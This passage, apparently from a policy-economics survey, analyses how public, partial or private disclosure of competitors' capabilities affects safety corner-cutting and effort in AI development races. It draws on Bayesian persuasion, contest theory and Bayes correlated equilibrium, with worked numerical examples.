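Proof that the technology works is different, since a technology can be certain to work while the winner remains in doubt. In the logistic model somebody always wins. Suppose instead that the technology has a 50 per cent chance of being impossible, in which case the race ends without a winner or a disaster. This halves both the expected benefit and the expected harm of every safety cut, so competitors choose the same safety levels as before. Proof that the technology works would double the disaster risk by ruling out that outcome, but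 it would not change anyone's precautions unless it also changed beliefs about m or brought more money and competitors into the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat budgets and the number of competitors as fixed.

Uncertainty about who will win a race is easy to confuse with uncertainty about whether the technology is possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose between racing, with a safety level of 0.85, and pausing, with a safety level of 1. It describes its parameter σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and concludes that certainty on this point encourages racing. In the equations, however, σ is 1/m, and one of the states always wins, even if both pause. The result is therefore about certainty over who will win.

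Interpreted that way, the model implies that in a more decisive race, the potential disaster must be worse to make a mutual pause possible, and far worse to rule out mutual racing. Suppose two states are level, the loser gets nothing, and the harm of a disaster is measured in units of the value of a safe victory. At σ = 0.1 (m = 10), a mutual pause is an equilibrium only if the harm is at least 1.59, and mutual racing remains an equilibrium until the harm reaches about 8.9. At σ = 0.2 (m = 5), where the race is less decisive, these thresholds fall to 0.76 and about 2.2. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* does not compare information regimes, and only conjectures that uncertainty about who is ahead would also make a pause more stable.

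The logistic model also assumes that competitors cannot choose what to reveal and that their capabilities are fixed from the start, which limits what it can show about disclosure. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms build up capability over time, hiding it makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons restraint can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. Private information does not have this effect in a race that consists of a single choice.

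In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir model innovation contests in which participants learn whether a project is feasible from their own work and from their rivals' progress. News that a rival has advanced can reduce doubts about the project, but it can also discourage those who have fallen behind. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier model by Choi in which one firm's early success always helps the other by showing that the task is easier than it might have been. In *Fighting for Lemons*, losing an early round is good news about the prize because it suggests that the rival values it highly. This can offset the discouragement of falling behind, and total incentives to compete are higher with private than with public information.

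These models measure effort or innovation and leave out accidents, so an outcome that the organiser counts as a success may be an acceleration from the point of view of safety. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) looks for the contest that makes innovation most likely when nobody knows whether it is feasible. If the whole prize goes to the first to succeed, no disclosure policy does better than announcing any success at once. A government that wanted a dangerous technology to arrive later would have reason to avoid that arrangement.

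## Disclosure as a design problem

A government that tests both laboratories in a race has options between silence and full publicity. It could publish a pass or fail instead of the scores, report only some findings, or use a test that it knows will miss things. Economists treat the choice among such options as a design problem. The designer is whoever chooses what evidence to produce and who sees it. Before knowing the facts, the designer adopts a disclosure rule, which specifies the message that will follow each finding. A partial revelation is a rule under which competitors learn something about capabilities but not everything.

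### Persuading a rational audience

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a designer can often influence people who know exactly what it is doing. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants the right verdict. The judge initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, and will convict if that reaches 50 per cent. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report all the results.

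The judge acquits every defendant if the investigation uncovers nothing, and convicts 30 per cent of them if it uncovers everything. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, so an incriminated defendant has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty. This is rational, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she acquitted everyone.

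The judge ends at 50 per cent in 60 cases and at zero in 40, so her posterior beliefs average to her prior of 30 per cent, as they would with any evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction on the designer, who can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior by choosing a suitable disclosure rule. The designer can therefore choose the beliefs first and then work out which messages create them.

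### The risk curve and its envelope

Suppose a designer wants to minimise disaster risk in a race between two rivals who see the same public messages. Let p be their shared belief that the race is close. The risk function R(p) gives the disaster risk that results when they hold this belief and act on it. If a rule leaves them with belief p₁ in a share w of cases and with p₂ in the rest, the average risk is

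wR(p₁) + (1 − w)R(p₂).

On a graph of R, this is the height at the prior of the straight line between the two points. The designer wants it to be as low as possible. The lowest heights for all priors form the convex lower envelope of R, which has the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the graph from end to end. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the concave upper envelope instead, because their designer maximises a payoff.

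If R is convex, curving upwards like a bowl, the string follows the curve. Every line between two points on the curve lies above it, so news can only increase the average risk and the designer should say nothing. If R is concave, curving downwards like a dome, the string runs straight from one end to the other and full disclosure is best. When R is neither, the string may follow the curve in some places and bridge it in others. If the prior lies along a bridge, the best rule moves the rivals to the beliefs at its two ends. The rule is partial if either of those beliefs falls short of certainty. Writing r(p) for the envelope, partial revelation beats both silence and full disclosure when

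r(p) < R(p) and r(p) < pR(1) + (1 − p)R(0).

The first inequality means that some disclosure is better than none, and the second that full disclosure goes too far.

The curve depends on the designer's aims as well as the audience's behaviour. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist who can pay for a study to influence a politician. The lobbyist's favourite policy is a weighted average of the policy that is best for society and a fixed policy that its clients want whatever the facts. The lobbyist should pay for a study that reveals everything if the weight on the best policy is above one half, and for no study if it is below. This holds however extreme the fixed policy is, so even a strongly biased designer may disclose everything if what it wants depends enough on the facts.

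### A warning system for two rivals

An example with invented numbers shows how partial revelation can reduce risk. Two rivals cut corners only if they think the probability p that the race is close is above 0.4. The disaster risk R is 0.5 when they cut corners and zero when they do not. R is therefore zero up to p = 0.4 and 0.5 beyond that. The envelope is also zero up to p = 0.4, but then rises in a straight line to 0.5 at p = 1.

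If the prior probability that the race is close is 0.6, the rivals cut corners unless they learn something, so silence gives a risk of 0.50. Full disclosure reassures them in the 40 per cent of races that are not close, which lowers the risk to 0.30. The envelope at 0.6 is lower still, at 0.167. To reach it, the designer has to ensure that the rivals put the probability of a close race at 0.4 two thirds of the time and are certain the race is close the other third. It can do this by reporting "not close" in every race that is not close and in 44 per cent of those that are.

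Of 90 such races, 54 would be close and 36 distant. The designer reports "not close" in all 36 distant races and in 24 of the close ones. When the rivals hear "not close", the race is close in 24 of 60 cases, or 40 per cent, and they hold back. In the other 30 races the designer reports "close" and the rivals cut corners, which causes 15 disasters on average. Full disclosure would cause an average of 27 disasters, and silence would cause 45.

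The rivals know that "not close" is false two times out of five, but they still have good reason to find it reassuring, because without it they would put the chance of a close race at three in five. Ignoring the message would leave them with a worse estimate. The designer can achieve the same effect without saying anything false by using a test that detects a close race 56 per cent of the time and never gives a false alarm. "No warning" then takes the place of "not close". Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, gives the example of a school that counts attendance towards its grades so that employers can't read a student's ability exactly from the grade.

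Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of this rule hold more generally. First, an audience takes the action the designer likes least only when it is certain that the action is right for it. Here, the rivals cut corners only in races that are close. Second, when the audience does what the designer wants, it is usually on the verge of doing something else. If the message "not close" left the rivals' estimated probability of a close race well below 0.4, the designer could have sent it in more of the close races.

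With a prior of 0.3, the rivals are careful from the start, and the risk is zero if the designer discloses nothing. No message can improve on that, and full disclosure would raise the risk to 0.15 by alarming the rivals in the 30 per cent of races that are close. The designer therefore has to know what the rivals already believe to tell whether evidence will help.

Partial revelation can also improve very little on full disclosure. Take the earlier case of two level rivals with e = 0.9 who think that the decisiveness of their race, m, is equally likely to be 2 or 10. Their risk stays at zero until they put the probability that m is 10 at about 3 per cent, then rises along a dome-shaped curve to 0.78 when they are certain of it. The envelope is a straight line across almost the whole range. Full disclosure gives a risk of 0.389 and the best partial rule 0.378. The gap is small because these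 rivals take full precautions only if a message leaves them nearly certain that m is 2, so the designer can send that message in very few of the cases where m is 10.

### Coarse announcements in the race model

When competitors can differ by any amount, their belief is no longer a single number that can be plotted on one axis of a graph. Kamenica reports that the best rule is extremely hard to compute in general. One can still compare particular rules. Armstrong and colleagues consider only the three regimes, but their model is simple enough to test a partial rule by hand.

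With two bitter enemies again (e = 1, μ = 1.5) and public information, a leader whose advantage is at least e does not need to compromise on safety. It therefore seems sensible to announce only whether the gap is at least e and, if so, who leads. The safe races would stay safe, and nobody would find out that a race was very close.

Suppose the teams know nothing else, not even their own capabilities. The gap is at least 1 in one race out of nine, since (0.5/1.5)² = 1/9. The leader then takes full precautions and there is no risk. In the other eight ninths of races, the teams learn only that the gap is below 1. Without any announcement, a safety cut of ε would raise a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, or 2ε/3. The cut changes the winner only in very close races, and these now make up a larger share of the possibilities, so the increase becomes (2ε/3)/(8/9) = 3ε/4. Winning is worth s, which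 makes the gain 3sε/4. The cost is still ε/2. Setting the two equal gives s = 2/3, for a risk of 1/3, and the overall risk is

8/9 × 1/3 = 8/27, or about 0.296.

This is much better than 0.52 under full publicity but worse than 0.25 under silence. When nobody announces wide leads, each team must allow for a lopsided race, where a small cut in safety would be pointless. Once the rule excludes that possibility, teams lower their safety from 0.75 to 0.67 in all the remaining races. This adds more risk than the announcement removes from the lopsided ones.

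The result changes if each team knows its own capability. The risk is then 0.50 without an announcement, and solving for the new equilibrium gives about 0.47 with the coarse rule, which is now lower than under either silence or full publicity. A team with a capability below 1 behaves as it would without the rule, because the lack of an announcement can rule out only rivals it would have lost to anyway. Only stronger teams become less careful, since they can no longer hope for a very weak rival, and the effect is small. The strongest possible team lowers its safety from 0.75 to 0.70.

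Even for teams that know nothing, selective disclosure can be safer than silence. Suppose the designer announces only near-ties, where the gap is below 0.1. In the 13 per cent of races with an announcement, safety falls to 0.10. In the others, each team knows that a cut in safety smaller than 0.1 cannot change the winner. A larger cut would lose a team more through reduced safety than it gained through a better chance of winning, so both teams choose full safety. The overall risk is 0.116, less than half the risk under silence. If the designer announces only gaps below 0.02, the overall risk falls to about 0.026.

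Both rules reveal part of the truth, but they have opposite effects on teams that hear nothing. Disclosing only the most lopsided races makes those teams more reckless, while disclosing only the closest races makes them more careful. Like the warning system, the near-tie rule alarms a few competitors, and the absence of an alarm reassures the rest.

This scheme would be difficult to use in practice. The designer would have to measure the gap very precisely, since 0.02 is little more than 1 per cent of the capability range. The result also depends on the better performer always winning. If luck could decide the race, small cuts would be worth something even when the designer stayed silent. The designer would also have to go through with an announcement that makes disaster nearly certain in that particular race.

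### Origins in arms control research

The envelope method comes from research on nuclear disarmament talks. In the mid-1960s, the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton, to study its negotiations with the Soviet Union in Geneva. Robert Aumann, one of the project's game theorists, described the work in *An interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart, 2006). He and his colleague Michael Maschler noticed that the two sides met repeatedly and that neither knew how many weapons the other had. The Soviets could learn something about the American arsenal from whatever the Americans proposed in one round, and change what they did in later rounds.

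Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns reported their results to the agency between 1966 and 1968. For many years almost nobody could get hold of the reports, and Hart recalls enthusiasts passing round bootleg copies. MIT Press published five of the reports as a book in 1995. According to the publisher's description, the three wanted to solve the problem of gradual disarmament, in which neither side knew what any given agreement would be worth to it.

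In their basic model, two sides play the same game repeatedly, and one side's gain always equals the other's loss. Only one side knows which of several possible games they are playing. The other sees its opponent's moves but not the payoffs. For example, suppose a raider knows which of two depots contains weapons and the guard does not. In each round, the raider attacks one depot and the guard leaves one unprotected. The raider gains 1 if it attacks the weapons depot when that depot is unprotected. A raider that always attacks the weapons depot soon reveals where the weapons are, and from then on the guard protects that depot and the raider gains nothing. If the raider ignores what it knows and picks a depot at random, it gains an average of 1/4 per round indefinitely.

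In other games the informed side should act openly on what it knows. For example, if one depot contains a trap and no weapons, the raider should always avoid it, even though the guard will then learn where the trap is. The contents list of the 1966 report, which Aumann (2025) reprints as *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, shows separate sections on a case in which information has no long-run benefit, one in which a player should disclose it, and one in which a player should disclose part of it.

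Sorin, a game theorist who reviewed the 1995 book, explains how one result covers all these cases. Let u(p) be the informed side's payoff per round if it never uses its information and the other side's belief is p. By randomising its moves with odds that depend on what it knows, the informed side can lead the other to any set of posteriors that averages to p. The most it can secure in the long run is therefore the concave upper envelope of u. Kamenica and Gentzkow later applied the same construction to their payoff curve.

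However, the reports were about what a state reveals through its actions, and their model had no designer who announces a disclosure rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain why the mathematics is nevertheless the same. In an infinitely long game, the payoffs from the first few rounds do not affect the average, so the informed side can use its early moves purely as signals. The equilibrium concept also implicitly allows it to commit to a plan. Kamenica notes that the technique remained a tool for analysing repeated games for decades, and that a model with an explicit choice of information seems to have been important for its wider use.

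Most of the original results also assume that the two sides have completely opposed interests, which rules out a shared wish to avoid disaster. Only the last of the five papers drops this assumption. According to Sorin, it shows that incomplete information, mistrust and the possibility of cheating can prevent two sides from cooperating in equilibrium, even when cooperation would be better for both. It also describes agreements that the two sides reach in stages, through partial disclosures and jointly run lotteries.

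### What the method assumes

The designer needs commitment, meaning that it can bind itself to a disclosure rule and competitors believe it will follow that rule. In the warning system, a designer that has just found a close race would always rather say "not close", and if the rivals expected it to do so, they would learn nothing from the message. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to several institutions that make commitment plausible. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol patients, and some companies run public tests whose results the audience can see. The designer may even be free to withhold results, as long as the rivals know which test it ran and it cannot fake what it does report. A designer with weaker commitment can do no better, and in the example no other form of public communication could bring the risk below 0.167.

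The calculation also assumes that the designer and the rivals share the same prior. Suppose the designer is right that 60 per cent of races are close, but the rivals believe it is 75 per cent. "Not close" then lowers their belief only to 57 per cent, so they cut corners in every race and the risk is 0.50. If the designer were more cautious and reported "not close" in only 20 per cent of close races, the message would lower the rivals' belief to 37.5 per cent and the risk would be 0.24. Kamenica describes work by Kosterina on designers who do not know the audience's prior and prepare for the worst one. Under the best rule in that case, unlike with a shared prior, the audience is sometimes uncertain of the true state when it does what the designer dislikes.

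Not knowing how the rivals will respond has a similar effect. If their threshold for cutting corners is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.4, a rule that leaves them at 0.4 fails half the time, and the risk is then 0.33, which is worse than under full disclosure. A rule that leaves them at 0.3 works in either case and gives a risk of 0.21. In theory, the best rule leaves the audience exactly at the point where it would change its mind, so a designer who is unsure where that point is should usually leave a margin.

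With two rivals, the same belief may lead to several equilibria. Suppose that at any belief between 0.2 and 0.4, each rival holds back if it expects the other to do so and cuts corners otherwise. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the audience settles ties in the designer's favour, and analyses with several competitors often similarly assume that they play the equilibrium the designer prefers. If so, the warning system works as before. A designer that feared the worse equilibrium would have to bring the rivals' belief down to 0.2, where holding back is the only equilibrium. It could then say "not close" in only one out of six close races, and the risk would be 0.25. That is still lower than under full disclosure, but partial revelation would lose more than three fifths of its apparent advantage.

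The rivals may also have other sources of evidence. The best partial rule leaves a rival on the verge of changing its mind, when a little more information is most useful to it, so the rule also creates a strong motive for spying. Kamenica reports Matyskova's result that the designer can always choose a rule under which the audience has no wish to investigate further, but that having to prevent further investigation can only leave the designer worse off.

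Other organisations may publish evidence too. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) models several experts who commit to disclosure rules before the audience chooses one expert to listen to. If each expert thinks there is even a small chance that another shares the audience's preferences, the audience learns everything it needs in every equilibrium. Evaluators competing for the attention of the same laboratories could therefore find a partial disclosure rule impossible to sustain. The result does not apply to experts who all want exactly the same thing, so several agencies that cared only about preventing a disaster might still be able to keep to a partial rule.

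Finally, both rivals must see the same message, because the envelope argument fails when rivals care about each other's actions and receive private messages.

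## Partial revelation when competitors adjust their effort by degrees

The rivals in the warning system either cut corners or did not, but real competitors can also make smaller adjustments, such as hiring a few more engineers or buying somewhat more computing power. Economists model such gradual choices as contests, in which each competitor spends effort it cannot get back and one of them wins a prize. In a lottery, or Tullock, contest, a competitor's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, as if each unit of effort were a ticket. In an all-pay contest, whoever makes the most effort always wins.

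Most research on disclosure in contests asks how an organiser can get the most effort out of the participants. A designer who wants to slow a race has to use the same results to find what produces the least effort. Denter and Sisak (2010), in *Where Ignorance is Bliss, ’tis Folly to be Wise*, come close to this approach because they treat rival lobbyists' effort as waste. They mention nuclear arsenals as another application, citing the United States' announcement that it had 5,113 warheads in September 2009.

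The reverse reading has limits because effort is not the same as disaster risk. In these models, effort harms only the competitor that exerts it, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* research creates a danger that all firms share. A race can also become more dangerous without extra effort if competitors speed up by giving up safety, as in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

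### Total effort in a lottery contest

Suppose competitor A values the prize at 1 and competitor B values it at v. B knows v, but A knows only the possible values and their probabilities. v can represent B's capability as well as how much B wants the prize. For example, v = 4 can mean that B wants the prize four times as much as A does, or that B needs a quarter of the resources A needs to make the same effort.

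If A's effort is a and B's is b, B expects vb/(a + b) − b. It adds effort until another unit would bring in no more than it costs, which happens when va/(a + b)² = 1, or

a + b = √(va).

A faces the same trade-off but has to average over B's possible values, so it sets the average of b/(a + b)² equal to 1. Substituting b = √(va) − a gives

√a = E[1/√v] / (1 + E[1/v]),

where E stands for the average over the possible values of v. Average total effort is √a times the average of √v, which is

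E[√v] × E[1/√v] / (1 + E[1/v]).

If the designer reveals v, this becomes v/(1 + v). The table compares silence with full disclosure when B has two equally likely values.

| Possible values of v | Actual value | Total effort, silence | Total effort, full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 4 | 1 | 0.462 | 0.500 |
| | 4 | 0.923 | 0.800 |
| | Average | 0.692 | 0.650 |
| 1 or 1/4 | 1 | 0.429 | 0.500 |
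| | 1/4 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| | Average | 0.321 | 0.350 |

Disclosure slows the race by 6 per cent when B could be either equal to A or stronger, and speeds it up by 9 per cent when B could be either equal or weaker. Denter and Sisak point out that competition is fiercest between similar rivals. A tries harder than it would without disclosure if it learns that B is its equal, and eases off if it learns that B is much stronger or much weaker.

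These changes matter more when B is strong, because total effort is √v times √a. In the first case, the strong version of B is the one mismatched with A. When A learns it faces this version, it eases off, and B then eases off too, because a strong competitor's effort is a strategic complement to its rival's here. In the second case, the stronger version of B is A's equal, so most of the effect comes from A trying harder against it. When A eases off against the weak version, B does slightly more, because their efforts are strategic substitutes.

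The first case also shows that full disclosure can make disaster more likely than silence does, even though it lowers average effort. Suppose a disaster becomes likely only once total effort passes 0.48. Total effort passes that level in every race under full disclosure, but only when B is strong under silence.

### Two possible values and three

When B has just two possible values, no partial disclosure rule can produce more total effort than the better of silence and full disclosure. Zhang and Zhou (2016) showed this in *Information Disclosure in Contests* using Kamenica and Gentzkow's envelope method. The result holds because the curve of total effort against A's belief bends the same way along its whole length.

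Whether silence or full disclosure produces more effort depends on the geometric mean of B's two possible values, which is the square root of their product. Silence produces more effort if this mean is greater than A's own value, and full disclosure does if it is smaller. The table shows one case of each, with geometric means of 2 and 1/2 and a value of 1 for A. The odds of B's two values don't affect which policy produces more effort. A designer who wants a slower race can choose the policy that produces less, but needs to know how A's value compares with B's possible values. A designer who gets that comparison wrong will speed the race up.

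When B has three or more possible values, partial revelation can do better than revealing everything or nothing. The proof in Zhang and Zhou's 2014 working paper starts from a belief that gives some probability to at least three values. Except at isolated values of A's prize, the effort curve bends upwards when this belief shifts in some directions, so the designer can gain by splitting it into beliefs that cover fewer values. The designer can repeat this until each message leaves A with at most two possibilities. The two-value rule then determines whether to hide a given pair of values behind one message, and the designer only has to decide how to divide up a value that could be paired with several others.

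The same algebra works for a designer who wants less effort, because the curve also bends downwards in other directions. Suppose A's value is still 1 and B's is equally likely to be 1/4, 1 or 4. Total effort is 0.495 under silence and 0.500 under full disclosure. Hiding whether B's value is 1/4 or 1 slows the race because the geometric mean of those two values is below A's value, while revealing whether it is 1 or 4 slows the race because their geometric mean is above A's value. The geometric mean of 1/4 and 4 equals A's value, so revealing which of them is true makes no difference.

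The race is therefore slowest, with total effort of 0.481, when the disclosure rule reveals only whether B is at its strongest. It is fastest, with total effort of 0.528, when the rule reveals only whether B is at its weakest. Both rules use two messages and reveal one of B's three values exactly, but total effort under either silence or full disclosure falls between these two figures.

Sometimes the best rule is also partly random. In Zhang and Zhou's example, A's value is 2.5 and B's is equally likely to be 1, 4 or 9. To get the most effort, the designer sends one message when B's value is 1 and another when it is 4. When it is 9, the designer sends the first message about 67 per cent of the time and the second otherwise, so A never learns for certain that it faces the strongest rival. Total effort is 1.447, compared with 1.432 under silence and 1.403 under full disclosure, so the best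 rule gains only about 1 per cent over silence.

*Persuasion and Matching* (2023) extends the model to a continuous range of values. Full disclosure still produces the most effort if A is strong enough. Against stronger rivals, the best rule can pair B's possible values, matching the highest with the lowest and working inwards. Each message then leaves A unsure which of two very different rivals it faces.

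### When weak competitors drop out

Zhang and Zhou assume that B makes some effort whatever its value. But B's best effort is √(va) − a, which is positive only if a is smaller than v, so a weak rival stays out if A tries hard enough. *Partial Information Disclosure in a Contest* (Clark and Kundu, 2021) shows that when this can happen, partial revelation may be best even if B has only two possible values.

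In Clark and Kundu's example, A values the prize at 16. B values it at 4 if strong and 1 if weak, and there is a 30 per cent chance that B is strong. Total effort is 1.49 with no disclosure and 1.62 with full disclosure. It rises to 1.72 under a rule that identifies a weak B five sevenths of the time and sends a second message in all other cases, which leaves A 60 per cent sure that B is strong. After the second message, A makes a large effort and a weak B makes none.

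A designer who wants to slow this race should sometimes expose a strong rival instead. Suppose the designer identifies B as strong in two out of nine cases where B is strong, and otherwise stays silent. When A hears nothing, its belief that B is strong falls from 30 to 25 per cent, the point at which a weak B stops competing. Total effort is then 1.38, lower than under full disclosure or none, and the effort curve shows that no other rule reduces it further.

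With B's values still at 1 and 4, Clark and Kundu's formulas give a different pair of rules as A gets stronger:

| A's value | Most effort | Least effort |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Silence | Full disclosure |
| 2 to 4 | Full disclosure | Silence |
| 4 to 8 | Full disclosure | Silence if a strong B is unlikely, otherwise partial revelation |
| Above 8 | Partial revelation if a strong B is unlikely, otherwise silence | Silence if a strong B is unlikely, otherwise partial revelation |

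So a simple reversal works only while no competitor drops out. Above a value of 8, disclosing nothing can be the best rule for a designer who wants a fast race and, at different odds, for one who wants a slow race.

Dropping out also undermines the method of looking at pairs. If B's value can be 1, 4 or 9 and A's is 16, Zhang and Zhou's rule implies that full disclosure produces the most effort. In one such case, Clark and Kundu find a partial disclosure rule that produces effort of 3.61, compared with 3.55 under full disclosure and 3.53 under silence. They conjecture that the best messages in such cases may have to leave A with more than two possibilities.

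### All-pay contests and correlated strengths

In an all-pay contest, even a tiny advantage in effort wins the prize, so competitors have to be unpredictable. If two rivals both value the prize at 1 and know it, each picks its effort at random between 0 and 1, and their combined effort averages 1, the full value of the prize. If one values it at 2 and the other at 1, their combined effort averages only 0.75, because the weaker rival often makes no effort.

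Kuang, Zhao and Zheng (2018), in *Information Design in Simultaneous All-Pay Auction Contests*, study two competitors who each know their own value but not the other's. The values may be correlated, and a designer sends both competitors the same message. Suppose each value is independently 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) with equal probability. Total effort is then 1.25 if the designer reveals nothing and 1.125 if the designer reveals both values. Their design raises it to 1.4375 by announcing "equal" whenever the values match and in half of the cases where they differ. That message is correct two thirds of the times it is sent.

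Correlation matters because it changes what a competitor can infer about its rival from its own strength. After "equal", a strong competitor expects a strong rival and has to keep up its effort, while a weak one expects a weak rival and thinks it has a chance. At a particular degree of correlation, the stronger competitor always wins, and the total effort of the two equals, on average, the value of the prize to the winner. Kuang and colleagues call such beliefs a ridge because effort can go no higher. The published version, *Ridge distributions and information design in simultaneous all-pay auction contests* (2024), describes all the distributions with this property.

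What is best for the organiser of a sales contest would be the worst outcome for a designer trying to calm a race. That designer can do well with a much simpler rule, which is to announce when both competitors are weak and otherwise say nothing. The table applies Kuang and colleagues' formulas to values of 1 and 2, with strong and weak equally common. (For silence in the first row, their working paper prints 0.73, but their formula gives 0.79.)

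| Chance that the values match | Silence | Full disclosure | Announcing only weak pairs | Rule for most effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 1.44 |
| 80% | 1.57 | 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

In all three rows, no public rule that treats the two competitors alike produces less effort than making an announcement only when both are weak. When the values are independent, this rule cuts effort by 40 per cent compared with silence. A weak competitor that hears no announcement knows that its rival is strong, so it gives up, and strong competitors can then halve their effort. But when both are weak, the announcement raises their effort from 0.5 to 1. That could be a bad trade-off if poorly equipped laboratories are the most likely to have accidents.

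Full disclosure slows the race in the last two rows but speeds it up in the first. When strong competitors nearly always face weak ones, effort is already low without disclosure, and full disclosure mainly shows the few evenly matched competitors that they are evenly matched.

### Conditions behind the results

In all these models, a designer commits to its rule in advance and sends its messages publicly. The prize is fixed, and competitors choose their effort once and agree with the designer about the initial odds. In all of them, news of an even match raises effort and news of a mismatch lowers it. The models differ in which effect is larger, partly because luck plays different roles in them.

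Serena (2021), in *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants’ types*, provides a comparison, because he studies a lottery contest in which both competitors have private strengths. Giving them the same independent, equally likely values of 1 and 2 as before produces these levels of effort:

| Disclosure rule | Lottery contest | All-pay contest |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.708 | 1.250 |
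| Full disclosure | 0.708 | 1.125 |
| Announcing only strong pairs | 0.714 | 1.167 |
| Announcing only weak pairs | 0.700 | 0.750 |

Disclosure has little effect in the lottery contest, where the rule that produces the most effort produces only 2 per cent more than the rule that produces the least. In the all-pay contest the difference is 67 per cent. The ranking of the rules also changes. Serena proves that announcing only strong pairs produces the most effort of any such rule in his contest, but in the all-pay contest it produces less effort than disclosing nothing. A designer therefore needs to know how decisive a race is to predict how much disclosure will change effort, and sometimes to predict whether effort will rise or fall.

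Serena also finds that the odds of a competitor being strong matter when both sides' strengths are private, although they do not in Zhang and Zhou's two-value case. Silence produces less effort than full disclosure if more than half of competitors are strong, and more if fewer than half are. When most competitors are strong, a weak one under silence expects its rival to think the race is even and try hard, which discourages it. When most are weak, a strong competitor under silence expects a weak rival to think the race is even and try hard, which spurs the strong competitor to do more.

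These models all concern evidence of competitors' strength, but evidence of how much effort a rival has already made works differently. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal Sequential Contests*, studies competitors who act at different times and may see earlier efforts. Each additional disclosure of earlier effort raises total effort, so a designer who wants less effort should hide all of it. In a lottery contest, five competitors who act one after another, each seeing all earlier efforts, make more total effort than 24 who act at the same time.

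## Public announcements, private messages and mediators

A designer can announce a fact publicly to competing laboratories or tell each one privately. The effects can be very different, because after a public announcement each laboratory also knows that its rival has heard the news and may act on it.

Suppose two laboratories each set their effort equal to the value they see in a technology plus half the effort they expect from their rival, so their actions are complements. News then raises that value by 1. If each laboratory hears the news privately and does not suspect that the other has heard it, each adds 1 unit of effort, for a total of 2. If the news is public, each also allows for the other's reaction and ends up adding 2 units (1 plus half of 2), for a total of 4, so publicity doubles the response. If their actions were substitutes, and each laboratory subtracted half the effort it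 expected from its rival, public news would add only two thirds of a unit each, or 1.33 in total, which is less than the 2 units that private news would add.

Publicity matters most with complements, because the news and the expected reaction to it push in the same direction. In a race driven by mutual fear, publicity makes reassuring news more calming and alarming news more dangerous.

### Recommendations that competitors want to follow

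The envelope argument cannot handle these beliefs about beliefs. Smolin and Yamashita (2025) explain in *Information Design in Smooth Games* that they form an infinite hierarchy, from what competitor A believes about the race to what A thinks competitor B believes, and so on. It is easier to start from actions. The designer privately recommends an action to each competitor, who must want to follow the recommendation given everything it reveals. This requirement is called an obedience condition. The designer loses nothing by using only such recommendations, since "hold back" can replace any message that would lead a competitor to hold back.

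Let π(a, ω) be the probability that the state of the world is ω and the designer recommends the actions a. Competitor i obeys if, for every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′,

Σ π(a, ω)[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, ω)] ≥ 0,

where uᵢ is its payoff, a₋ᵢ stands for the other competitors' actions, and the sum runs over those actions and the states. A plan that satisfies this condition for everyone and keeps the prior odds of each state is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium and the Comparison of Information Structures in Games*, prove that these plans are exactly the outcomes that a designer can bring about by giving competitors information.

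For example, suppose half of all races are close, and each of two laboratories either rushes or holds back. This table shows what a laboratory gains by rushing instead of holding back:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Close race | 4 | 2 |
| Distant race | −1 | −1 |

Rushing in a close race is worth less if the rival rushes too, so the two laboratories' actions are substitutes. If the designer says nothing, both laboratories always rush. Under full disclosure, they rush only in close races. Half of the races are close, so in 100 races, 100 of the 200 laboratories rush. Under the best public rule, the designer recommends holding back in every distant race and in a quarter of the close ones, and 75 laboratories rush.

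Private messages can reduce this to 50. The designer recommends that both laboratories hold back in distant races. In each close race, it recommends that one laboratory, chosen at random, hold back and the other rush. A laboratory told to hold back could be in any of the 50 distant races or in one of the 25 close races where its rival is rushing. By rushing, it would gain 2 in each of those 25 close races and lose 1 in each of the 50 distant ones. The gains and losses cancel, so it has no reason to disobey. The plan would fail if the laboratories compared messages, because different recommendations would reveal that the race was close.

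Fewer laboratories rush under the private plan, but at least one rushes in 50 races, compared with 37.5 under the public rule. The private plan is therefore safer if a disaster requires both laboratories to be careless, but the public rule is safer if one careless laboratory is enough to cause one.

Swapping the 4 and the 2 in the table makes the actions complements. A laboratory now gains most from disobeying when its rival rushes, so the designer should give both the same recommendation, and it can do this publicly. If it recommends holding back in every distant race and in half of the close ones, 50 laboratories rush, as before. However, this works only if each laboratory trusts the other to obey. When the recommendation is to hold back, one race in three is close, so a laboratory that expects its rival to rush would gain by rushing too. To prevent this with public messages, the designer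 has to recommend holding back in only a quarter of the close races, and 75 laboratories then rush.

### Overreaction to public signals

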